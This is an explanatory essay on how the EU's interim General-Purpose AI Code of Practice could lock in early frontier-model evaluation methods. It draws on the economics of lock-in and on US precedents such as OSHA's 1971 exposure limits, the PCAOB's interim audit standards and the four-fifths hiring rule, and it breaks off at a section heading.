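# How stopgap safety codes for frontier AI can lock in their first evaluation practices

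## What a stopgap safety code is and what is meant to replace it

A stopgap safety code is a compliance document meant to apply only until a formal standard or a fuller rule replaces it. Regulators use one when a legal duty has to start on a fixed date but nobody has yet agreed how to meet it. The main current example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the EU code), especially its safety and security chapter, which covers testing of the most capable AI models.

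Researchers and companies call these frontier models, a loose term. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a more exact category that covers roughly the same models, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as the large language models behind chatbots do. Systemic risk is large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights. In practice, whether a model falls into this category depends on the computing power used to train it. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, put the threshold at 10²⁵ calculations during training and counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. Developers have since released much stronger models.

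### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, tends to do or could cause. Companies and regulators use evaluations to judge a model's risks. For example, to assess whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, evaluators might recruit two groups of people with no laboratory training and give both the same harmless stand-in task, such as planning how to grow and purify a safe microbe. One group can use the model, while the other can use only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, the model provides "uplift", and the size of the gap is evidence about the danger.

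The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives human uplift studies of this kind as one example of an evaluation method. Its other examples include question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (attacking the model to provoke harmful behaviour) and model organisms (models trained to have a bad trait so that researchers can study it). These methods differ a good deal in the effort they take and in what they can show. A question set may take an hour to run and shows roughly what the model knows. An uplift study can take weeks of people's time, but it gets closer to showing what somebody could do with that knowledge.

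### From the Act to the code to the standard

The EU system has three layers, and only the top one, the AI Act, binds every company. Article 53 of the Act sets documentation and copyright duties for all providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put the models on the market. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

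The evaluation duty is a single sentence long. Providers must test their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. This wording presupposes standardised protocols, but there was no European standard for testing these models when the duty began, and there still is none.

The EU code fills the gap for now. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and companies, academics and civil society groups took part. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, which Laura Caroli wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS after the first draft came out in November 2024, put attendance at the opening plenary at around 1,000. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose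 AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign any of the code, but the Act still applies to it. A provider that follows neither the code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Harmonised standards make up the bottom layer and follow a more formal procedure. The Commission sends a request to the recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI), stating which legal requirements the standard should cover. Experts in technical committees then write it. According to Caroli, most of them come from industry, with a smaller share from civil society and trade unions. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.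 As of October 2026, the Commission had issued no request for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025), which its research service keeps up to date.

Uplift studies show how the Act, the code and a standard can set requirements at different levels of detail. The Act requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art tools. In the code, Samwald and colleagues name uplift studies as one acceptable kind of evaluation and add general requirements for rigour and staffing. A standard could specify the protocol itself, such as how many participants to recruit and how to score them.

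### An adequate code and a presumption of conformity

A company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission, in its answers to common questions about AI standards, calls this a shift in the burden of proof and says the benefit is "unique to harmonised standards". The EU code has a lesser status. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than a company that devises its own method.

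The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, suspects that a company tested a model too lightly. If the company had followed a cited standard covering that point, the AI Office would have to prove the failure. If the company had followed the EU code, it could use that to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission would presumably give the argument weight because it endorsed the code. But the AI Office would have no presumption to overturn. Samwald and colleagues write in their chapter's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

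Some commentators have wrongly said that the code offers a "presumption of conformity", including CSET, which in July 2025 called this a strong incentive to sign. The mistake is understandable because the Act then allowed the Commission to approve a code by an implementing act (a binding measure that fills in the details of a law) and give it "general validity" across the Union. Caroli expected such approval to have effects similar to a presumption, but noted that in law only a harmonised standard can provide one. EU legislators have since removed the Commission's approval power and confirmed in writing that codes carry no presumption.

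The regulator can challenge a weak testing method in the EU code at any time. But if a standards committee copies that method into a harmonised standard and the Commission cites the standard, the regulator will have to argue against a legal presumption to demand a better method.

### The dates, and the missing end date

The code was due by 2 May 2025 under *Article 56* of the EU AI Act, which governs codes of practice. It came out almost ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties began. The Commission issued a favourable opinion on 1 August, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the year after that as a grace period, in which providers could work with the AI Office before the Commission gained powers to demand information, obtain access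 to models or order recalls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the code |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the EU code |
| 1 August 2025 | Commission opinion that the code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 53 and 55 begin for new models |
| 27 July 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the duties begins |
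| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 |

Enforcement started on schedule, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reported that day, but the Act sets no end date for the EU code. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published", which depends on a request that the Commission has yet to make. If the Commission never makes it, the stopgap can remain in place indefinitely without anyone having decided to keep it.

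Even the event is not fully defined. Article 55(2) refers only to publication, but in Recital 117, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, the presumption arises once a standard is published and the AI Office has assessed it as suitable to cover the relevant duties. A standard gives the presumption only for the duties it covers. If the first standard covered cybersecurity but not model evaluation, a sensible reading would let providers keep using the code for evaluation, though Article 55(2) does not settle the point.

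Under Article 56(8), the AI Office "shall, as appropriate, also encourage and facilitate the review and ..." of codes, in particular in light of emerging standards, and it must assist in assessing the standards that become available. This duty is binding but weak. It has no timetable, "as appropriate" lets the AI Office decide when to act, and nobody is obliged to finish a review. It is weaker than a review clause, which requires a re-examination by a set date, and weaker still than a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it.

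The safety and security chapter does not make up for this. None of its ten commitments and four appendices is devoted to the expiry or review of the chapter itself. The regular updates it requires are to each company's own safety framework. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published that March, included an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office on reviewing and adapting the code, but the final chapter has no such appendix. The recommendations would not have bound the AI Office, so the legal loss is small, but they would have given the code a published plan for its own revision.

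### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act, mainly to simplify it and postpone some of its deadlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) leaves Articles 53, 55 and 56(8) unchanged. The change that matters for the EU code is that, under Article 56(6), the Commission can no longer approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity. It now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, publishes that assessment, and regularly monitors whether the code is achieving its objectives. The legislators explained that formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity.

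The EU code can no longer be given general validity, which slightly lowers the risk of a stopgap becoming a permanent rule. General validity would have put the code inside a legal act, and changing the code might then have meant repeating the approval procedure. Under Article 56(9), the Commission can still set common rules of its own if it finds a code inadequate. But the amended text doesn't specify how often the "regular" monitoring must happen, and legislators didn't add an end date when they amended the provision.

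### Why regulators write codes early

The EU started with a code for practical reasons. Caroli points out that AI safety was a young field, only a handful of models met the systemic-risk threshold, and few providers had the expertise to manage such models. The duties were also due to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, and ordinary standardisation takes much longer. Caroli expected the code to govern only until standards emerged.

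Another part of the same Act suggests how waiting for standards can delay safety requirements. For high-risk AI systems, such as those used in certain medical or employment settings, the EU relied on harmonised standards from the start. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Meanwhile, legislators postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for systems that are, or are built into, regulated products. The duties supported by a code began on time. Missing standards were not the only cause of the postponement, since member states had also been slow to set up their national authorities.

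Delaying a code for frontier models would have been harmful because companies' voluntary safety practices were weak. When the EU code appeared, CSET summarised recent reviews of the leading companies. Hardly any had defined how much risk they would accept, and in one review fewer than half reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale threats such as biological or cyber terrorism. If the Commission had waited for a finished science of evaluation, companies would have kept choosing for themselves what to test, or whether to test at all.

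The case for writing a safety code early is strongest when knowledge is poorest, which is also when a drafter is most likely to pick a test that will not last. Samwald and colleagues concede that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". They mostly require state-of-the-art testing and offer particular methods as examples, which leaves room to drop an outdated test, though it is less certain that anyone will. For example, a company might have run the same uplift study on three generations of models. It would have trained staff and a contract with an outside laboratory, and the AI Office would know how to read the results. If the danger then shifted, say to models that can direct laboratory equipment with no amateur involved, the study would still produce a clean number every year but would measure little of the new danger. Regulators may go on requiring the first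 tests written into the EU code, or into any stopgap like it, after those tests have stopped measuring the risk.

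## How to tell a locked-in rule from one that is still right

A testing rule that has been in force for ten years may be locked in, or it may just be a good rule. Lock-in is the persistence of a rule because changing it is costly or difficult, after it has stopped serving its purpose well and a better rule is available. Anyone who thinks a rule is locked in should be able to show three things:

1. The rule no longer serves its purpose well.
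2. A better rule is available.
3. The rule stays in force because change is costly or blocked.

### What each condition requires

Showing that a rule fails its purpose requires knowing what the purpose was. An uplift study is meant to track a danger, so if its results hardly change while other evidence points to a growing threat, that counts against the study. Complaints that the study is expensive or old-fashioned are not evidence that it fails to track the danger.

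The better rule has to exist in a usable form. For a model evaluation, this means a protocol that a laboratory could run now and whose results someone other than its inventor has checked. If no such protocol exists, the regulator has a research problem and should probably keep the weak test while funding work on a stronger one. The new rule also has to be better after counting the cost of switching. A slightly more accurate test may not be worth retraining every evaluator in the industry.

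The observer should be able to identify the obstacle by saying who would have to act and what stops them. Wansley's *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* attributes the persistence of outdated US regulations to agency inaction, slow rulemaking and inattention to priorities. Inattention is a borderline case, because an agency that has merely overlooked a rule can fix the problem once somebody points it out. If nothing happens after that, some burden or blockage is probably preventing the change.

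A rule's age alone doesn't show whether it is locked in or still right. Countries have driven on the same side of the road for generations, and switching would be enormously expensive, but the rule is still right because it works and the other side would be no better. A young rule can lock in within a year or two if every developer builds its testing programme around it. We have to apply the same test even to the temporary exposure limits and audit standards that stayed in force for decades.

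It also helps to examine a code clause by clause, because a general duty to evaluate a model may still be sound when the specific method the code prescribes for it is obsolete. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that detailed technical specifications give developers clear guidance but go out of date sooner when the technology moves fast.

### How a method gets ahead and stays there

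The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the standard account of how an inferior option can win in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He modelled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. If one technology gets a few more early users by chance, it improves faster, which gives later users more reason to choose it and widens the gap. In the model, the economy can end up with a technology that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily dislodge. Foresight can make this worse, because people who expect the leader to win have another reason to choose it.

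The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which David (1985) made famous among economists in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. AcaWiki's summary of the article lists the three factors he identified. Typists' skills had to match the layout of the machines (technical interrelatedness), economies of scale helped the leading layout, and the investment was nearly irreversible because a trained typist could not easily unlearn the layout.

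Model evaluations have all three features to some degree. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, observe that evaluations make different systems comparable on a chosen dimension. A test therefore becomes more useful as it is used on more models. It also accumulates software, trained staff and past scores, which a new test lacks however well designed it is. An observer who suspects increasing returns can look at how people defend the test. If they mostly cite the number of companies using it and the years of comparable scores, and say little about what it measures, the test may be persisting because it is widely used.

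But a standard can be popular and hard to change without being locked in. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of reading notes unsympathetic to QWERTY's defenders, mentions writers who have gone to great lengths to argue that it is the most efficient layout. If they were right, QWERTY would not be locked in, because there would be nothing better to change to. A critic of an evaluation rule can easily fail to meet the same second condition, which is to show that a better alternative exists.

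Users may also fail to switch even when they all know that something better exists. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a gauge when more of the lines it connects with use it. If one railway alone switched to a better gauge, its trains could no longer run on its neighbours' lines, so each company waits for the others. Economists call this excess inertia. It can arise even when all the companies would be better off switching together, because none can be sure that the rest will follow.

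If one developer dropped a familiar safety test before its rivals did, customers could not compare its results with theirs, and officials might wonder why it had changed. The sign of a locked-in rule is that developers run a new test in-house, and perhaps praise it in consultations, but keep sending the regulator results from the old one. Some may also ask the regulator to set a date for everyone to switch.

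### A worked example with ten developers

In this invented example, ten developers all use an old test, and a better one is ready. Switching costs each developer a one-time €2 million for new software, staff training and a laboratory contract. Over the life of the new test, each developer that switches gains €0.5 million by finding some faults earlier, and the public gains €5 million from the lower risk.

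| | One developer switches | All ten switch |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | €2 million | €20 million |
| Gain to developers | €0.5 million | €5 million |
| Gain to the public | €5 million | €50 million |
| Net result for developers | −€1.5 million | −€15 million |
| Net result for everyone | +€3.5 million | +€35 million |

No developer switches, because each would lose €1.5 million by switching alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Yet by keeping the old test, the ten developers and the public together forgo €35 million.

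Suppose the regulator now requires the new test from a fixed date. Each developer still loses €1.5 million, but it can no longer lawfully save that money by staying with the old test, and no rival can undercut the others by holding back. The regulator would have to enforce the deadline, since every developer would still prefer to ignore it. The government could instead pay each developer its €1.5 million, and the public would still come out €35 million ahead.

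A deadline works differently if the obstacle is coordination. Suppose switching still costs a developer €2 million, but comparable results earn it €0.3 million for every other developer that uses the new test. A developer that switches alone loses €2 million. If all ten switch, each gains €2.7 million and nets €0.7 million. Switching is worthwhile only for a developer that expects at least seven of the other nine to switch too. A credible deadline may be nearly enough without penalties, because once developers believe it, complying is in their own interest. Their reaction to a deadline is therefore a rough way to tell the two problems apart. Developers should welcome it if they are waiting for one another, and will tend to resist it if they would bear a cost for the public's benefit.

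The same calculation can show that the old test is worth keeping. If the public gain in the first version were €1 million per developer instead of €5 million, each switch would cost €2 million and bring €1.5 million in total benefits. The new test would still measure the danger more accurately, but replacing the old one would waste money, so keeping the old one would not be lock-in.

### Money already spent, and the people who earn from the old test

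Once a developer has paid to set up a testing programme, its next evaluation under the old rule costs little, while the first one under a new rule carries the full cost of setting up. A regulator should count that difference, but not the money already spent, which is gone whichever test it chooses. People often confuse the two. A company that has spent millions may see a change as an admission that it wasted the money, or may want newer rivals to bear the same expense.

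An observer can tell switching costs from sunk costs by asking the developer for figures. Estimates of what new staff, equipment and delay would cost describe switching costs, while a reply that mainly lists what the developer has spent since the rule began describes sunk costs. A request to exempt existing models and apply the new test only to later ones also points to sunk costs, though such an exemption can be reasonable when retesting an old model would reveal little.

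Some organizations also have a direct interest in keeping the current method. Abdu and Jacobs note that the companies that build and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting its evaluations, and that the same evaluations serve as marketing, as governance and as evidence for or against regulation. A developer with a good score on an established test has reason to keep that test, and so does an outside laboratory that has bought the equipment and trained the staff to run it. They can keep the test in place without acting in bad faith, just by taking part when a replacement is discussed.

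If developers with high scores and laboratories with existing contracts oppose a new test, while researchers with no such stake support it, self-interest is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't prove the objection wrong. Mueller and Yoo observe that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have incentives that diverge from the public good. Because the people with a stake often know the test best, a regulator still has to check the objection on its merits, preferably by having both tests run on the same models.

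### Slow procedures and the ossification debate

In the United States, lawyers have argued for more than thirty years about whether procedure keeps agencies from acting. A federal agency usually makes a regulation by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and then issuing a final rule. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that extra procedures, analytical requirements and outside reviews had burdened this process, a problem known as ossification. In this account, courts demand fuller reasons, so officials spend longer building a record that will survive a lawsuit. The White House may also ask for a cost-benefit analysis. Because each new rule takes more staff time, officials begin fewer of them, abandon some, or turn to informal guidance instead. An old rule then stays in force because replacing it would take years.

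For a long time, most scholars accepted this claim on the strength of case studies. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested it using rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. They matched these to 2,718 final rules and compared the years up to 1975 with the supposedly ossified years after.

Most of the findings went against the thesis. The department issued over half again as many rules per year on average in the later period. It completed nearly 89 per cent of its proposals before 1976 and nearly 88 per cent afterwards, with no obvious shift to informal substitutes. The exception was that rules took longer to finish. The department finished about 80 per cent of them within roughly 200 days of proposing them in the earlier period, but only about 40 per cent in the later one. Even so, it finished about 65 per cent within a year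 and 90 per cent within roughly two years. Only seventeen rules took five years or more.

Some of the extra time was useful. The average final rule from the National Park Service, one of the department's agencies, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer public comments properly. Similarly, The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a 1992 study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong found almost no meaningful link between White House review and how long a rule took.

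The administrative lawyer Richard Pierce replied in the same journal with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He conceded that most rulemaking is not ossified and that he and others had often described the problem too broadly. He limited the claim to controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are only about a hundred a year. He also objected that Yackee and Yackee had measured from the published proposal, when much of the work is already done. In a study he cites of ninety EPA rulemakings, the period before the proposal averaged four years and the period after it averaged one and a half.

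Pierce is right about the missing years, but he overstates them. He applies the EPA ratio to the Interior rules and suggests that most of them really took six to eight years. But the EPA rules concerned toxic air pollution, and there is no reason to think an ordinary park regulation needed the same preparation. Pierce himself says most rules are unlike the EPA ones. He also grants that nobody had systematically measured the high-stakes rules his claim is about.

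A frontier evaluation requirement looks more like Pierce's high-stakes rule than like the average Interior regulation, so the reassuring averages may not apply to it. Yackee and Yackee also acknowledge that the data may miss changes that officials never propose because they expect a fight. This is a modest flaw in a study of how fast agencies write rules but a serious one in a study of lock-in, because a locked-in rule may be the kind that nobody proposes to change.

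Yackee and Yackee's findings raise the standard of proof for the third condition of the three-part test. A critic can't assume that procedure is the obstacle just because a rule is old and the agency has procedures. The critic should look for a revision that officials drafted and then shelved, a consultation with no result, or guidance issued to patch a rule the agency would rather replace. The critic should also check for changes in funding and political attention. At the Interior Department, agencies with falling budgets tended to issue fewer rules. Congress's interest seems to have mattered too, since the Fish and Wildlife Service increased its rulemaking by more than 170 per cent, largely after a new law gave it charge of endangered species. An evaluation rule may go unrevised because the responsible office has too few staff, and streamlining the procedure would not fix that.

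The American evidence also concerns a different procedure from the European one. The EU code has no set timetable for revision, so a revision could in principle be quick. Harmonised standards take far longer, as the delays over high-risk systems showed, so procedure is much more likely to hold up changes to a testing method once that method moves from the code into a standard.

### What a stable rule is worth

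A defender of an old rule can also argue that slow change is useful. In *Sticky Regulations*, Nielson (2018) defends regulations that agencies cannot change quickly. Regulators often need private companies to invest in things that don't exist yet, and companies invest more when they expect the rules to last long enough for them to recover their money. A slow procedure makes that expectation credible because even new officials with new ideas cannot overturn the rule at once. Nielson adds in *Optimal Ossification* that delay gives the public time to respond to the most significant rules, and that when the law changes too fast, confidence in it can fall.

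The argument also applies to model evaluation. A laboratory will hesitate to build a secure facility for biological testing if the required test may soon change. Developers have to book outside evaluators and computing time in advance, and scores from successive models are comparable only if the test stays roughly the same.

Switching to a better test can still be a mistake if the test won't stay in use long enough to recover the cost of switching. Suppose that the gains in the first version of the ten-developer example, €5.5 million per developer, arrive evenly over five years. The ten switches then bring in a total of €11 million a year and recover their €20 million cost after about 22 months. If the regulator dropped the new test after one year, the switches would have cost €20 million and brought only €11 million of benefit.

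The second condition should therefore include the stability lost in any replacement. The gain from a better test has to outweigh the lost comparability and the investment that companies will hold back if they expect another change soon. By this measure, some old rules that look locked in will be worth keeping for a while. Nielson does not say that slowness is always good or that every procedure is worth the burden it imposes.

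Stability cannot make up for a test that has stopped measuring the danger. A long planning horizon is valuable because it encourages investment in something useful, and a new laboratory built to run an uninformative test is a loss however well planned it was. Companies can also plan around a change if they know when or on what grounds it will come. Wansley proposes that an agency commit in advance to adopting a stricter rule later if a private party makes a credible case for it. Even without knowing exactly which test it would be running in five years, a company under such a rule would know what could change the requirement and could invest in equipment and staff useful for both the current test and its possible replacement.

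## Temporary rules that stayed in force for decades

Three American rules are old enough to try the three-part test on. In 1971 the federal government adopted several hundred limits on chemicals in workplace air, and most of them still apply. In 2003 a new audit regulator adopted the profession's own standards as interim rules, and it was still replacing them in 2024. In 1978 federal agencies published the four-fifths rule for spotting unfair hiring tests. Nobody called it temporary then, but it was an early, rough threshold, and employers now apply it to AI.

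### Workplace exposure limits from 1971

A permissible exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance that US law allows in the air workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces these limits. The 1970 law that created OSHA gave it two years to turn existing federal and industry standards into binding rules, so that it would have rules to enforce from the start. Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992) explains that OSHA could do this without a public hearing or comment.

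OSHA adopted the limits on 29 May 1971. Most came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a professional society. A law casebook, H2O's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, calls them "interim" standards. But Congress gave OSHA two years to adopt standards through a shortened process and set no end date for the standards themselves, so the limits stayed in force after that period ended.

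Changing a limit takes far more work. Besides the usual proposal and comments, OSHA has to hold a hearing if someone requests one and be ready to defend the result in court with substantial evidence. Since a 1980 Supreme Court ruling on benzene, it also has to show that workers face a significant risk at existing exposure levels. The new limit must be feasible for the industries concerned. By 1989 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for particular substances.

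That year OSHA tried to update the whole table at once, starting from the hygienists' newer recommendations. OSHA (1993) later reported that, of the 428 substances it considered, it had left the limits for 51 unchanged and raised one, so it lowered the limit or set a first one for the other 376. To cover them all in a single rule, OSHA judged feasibility for broad industry sectors rather than studying each substance in each kind of workplace.

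Companies sued over limits they thought too strict or unproven, and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, sued over some it thought too weak. On 7 July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down the whole rule. Judge Fay, who wrote the opinion, accepted that OSHA could handle many substances in one proceeding, but held that the evidence had to support each limit separately. OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the risk was significant and that industry could meet the new limit.

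The unions had won their case but disliked the result, because the court threw out the uncontested improvements along with the disputed limits. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have kept the limits nobody had challenged and sent only the disputed ones back to OSHA. OSHA returned to enforcing the older limits on 22 March 1993, according to *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*, a training page from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency.

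OSHA could still revise the limits one at a time, but the process was slow. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, found that OSHA's safety and health standards between 1981 and 2010 took from 15 months to 19 years to develop and issue, with an average of more than seven years. Experts and officials blamed extra procedures, shifting priorities and strict review by the courts. Because GAO counted the development work, its average should include much of the preparation time that Pierce said Yackee and Yackee had missed.

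If OSHA worked on ten substances at a time and spent seven years on each batch, it would need more than 260 years to redo the 376 changes of 1989. Meanwhile, some of the hazards are killing people. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, that federal accident investigators had urged OSHA to write a rule to prevent industrial dust explosions. Two years later, with no rule in place, a sugar dust explosion in Georgia killed 14 workers.

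### Whether the exposure limits are locked in

OSHA itself has provided the best evidence that the limits fail their purpose. In November 2015 its head, David Michaels, called them "dangerously out of date" and said that they did not protect workers. The trade magazine ISHN's report of his remarks, *OSHA* (2015), added that 95 per cent of the limits dated from 1971. A federal advisory council, FACOSH, similarly pointed out in *Recommendations for Consideration by the U.S. Secretary of Labor* (2019) that the limits took no account of 40 years of advances in technology and toxicology.

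Some of the 51 old limits that OSHA re-examined in the 1980s and left unchanged may still be right. Critics therefore have to make their case substance by substance, much as the court required OSHA to do.

Better limits are available for many substances. The hygienists still publish and update their list, and OSHA shows newer recommended limits beside its own for employers who want to go further. In a survey of the magazine ISHN's subscribers, reported in its article *OSHA's exposure limits are dangerously out of date*, 35 per cent of safety staff used the hygienists' values and 24 per cent used their company's own, which were almost always stricter than OSHA's. But 85 per cent still used the official limits. The magazine's subscribers are probably keener on safety than the average employer, so the official limits may matter even more elsewhere.

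OSHA can't simply adopt the hygienists' list, though, because the list is based on health and doesn't consider whether an industry can meet the limits, which OSHA has to prove. For some substances a better limit exists, but OSHA still lacks the feasibility evidence to put it into force.

The obstacle to change was a court ruling that struck down OSHA's revision of the 1971 limits after the agency had enforced it for a few years. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), OSHA asked the public for other ways to manage chemical exposure because of the difficulties with its existing approach. It has since tightened the limits for silica, in 2016, and beryllium, in 2017, each through a separate rule. Most of the 1971 table is still in force, and it is locked in for the substances where newer evidence supports a stricter and achievable limit.

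The limits stayed in place because OSHA needed a full case to change any one of them, though it had needed almost no evidence to adopt several hundred together. Model evaluations could become just as hard to revise if a regulator adopted fifty tests as a package and later had to prove the case against each one separately.

### Audit standards borrowed in 2003

Before 2002, American accountants largely wrote their own rules for auditing listed companies. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a regulator to oversee auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Audits could not stop while the PCAOB wrote new standards, so it needed a complete set at once. In April 2003 it adopted the standards of the profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The SEC (2024), the securities regulator that supervises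 the PCAOB, says it did so on an "interim, transitional basis".

The PCAOB and OSHA each adopted a fixed version of a document that was still being updated, so their rules missed later revisions. According to PCAOB's *Quality Control Standards*, the interim rules on how an audit firm checks its own work are the AICPA's texts as they stood on 16 April 2003. The AICPA could keep improving its standards for audits of private companies, but its changes would not apply to auditors of listed companies. OSHA had earlier done the same with the hygienists' list, keeping the legal limits at their 1968 values while the hygienists continued to revise theirs.

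Some interim standards lasted longer than others. The PCAOB replaced some of the most important within about a decade, including the risk assessment standards in 2010, and it rewrote the standard for the auditor's report in 2017. But after two decades, two foundations of the system still came from the interim set. One was the general duties of an auditor, such as independence, competence and professional scepticism, meaning a questioning attitude to what the client says. The other was the quality control rules, which cover how a firm makes sure that its auditors do their work properly.

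On 13 May 2024 the board adopted replacements for both. The PCAOB (2024) merged the scattered principles on general duties into a single standard, AS 1000, and acknowledged that nobody had significantly updated these rules since the interim adoption more than 20 years earlier. The board also made substantive changes. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported that auditors would have 14 days to assemble their final files after an audit, down from 45.

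The other replacement, QC 1000, covers quality control. The PCAOB issued a concept release in 2019, published a proposal in November 2022 and adopted the standard in May 2024. The SEC approved it that September, and the board scheduled it to replace the interim rules on 15 December 2025. The rewriting took about five years from the first consultation to approval, but it began 16 years after the board had adopted the interim rules.

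In November 2024, more than 21 years after the PCAOB adopted its interim standards, some of them still governed what auditors do about events that come to light after the date of the accounts or of the audit report, such as newly discovered facts that would have changed the auditor's opinion. *Here's What's On the Updated PCAOB Standard-Setting, Rulemaking Agendas* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2024) describes a project on these rules and a general project to decide whether to amend, replace or eliminate the remaining interim standards.

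### Whether the audit standards were locked in

There is less evidence that these rules had stopped working than there is for the exposure limits. When the PCAOB (2024) reviewed its progress, its chair, Erica Williams, described standards that were "out of date after decades without substantial revision". But a regulator announcing new standards has a reason to criticise the old ones, and a duty to be independent and sceptical does not become outdated in 20 years. The quality control rules are more likely to have stopped working, because they were written for a profession that regulated itself, and the PCAOB was created to end that arrangement.

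The board also faced no obstacle like the court ruling that blocked OSHA. It could replace a standard by consulting, voting and getting the SEC's approval, and it did so for risk assessment but left the quality control standards in place. The delay seems to have been mostly a matter of priorities. New scandals, new laws and inspection findings give a regulator reasons to take up one subject before others, and a rule that causes no crisis can wait for years. That makes this a borderline case under the three-part test.

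The interim standards stayed in force because they had no expiry date. The board called them interim, but the word had no legal effect. No one ever had to renew a standard to keep it. The EU code has the same weakness.

An audit firm that has built its manuals and training around an old standard has little reason to press for a new one. This could help explain why the rules faced so little pressure for change, but the PCAOB was able to replace other standards, which suggests that the firms' preference was not decisive.

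### The four-fifths rule for hiring tests

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* deal with hiring tests that look neutral but screen out one group more than another. US lawyers call this disparate or adverse impact. The Supreme Court recognised it as a basis for liability in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. In 1991, Congress wrote the principle into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. If a test has an adverse impact, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

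Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines together so that employers would face one set of principles. The agencies also needed a quick way to decide which differences in selection rates to investigate, so they generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

Suppose a screening test for a job passes 100 of 200 male applicants (50 per cent) and 35 of 100 female applicants (35 per cent). Dividing 35 by 50 gives 0.70, which is less than 0.80, so the result counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 40 women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the result would not have counted as such evidence.

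The ratio is only a starting point for deciding whether a test is lawful. An employer whose test produces a ratio of 0.70 may still be able to defend it by showing that it measures what the job requires. The guidelines also allow agencies to act on smaller differences, such as a ratio of 0.85, if they are statistically and practically significant, and to disregard larger differences that rest on small numbers.

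### Where the ratio misleads

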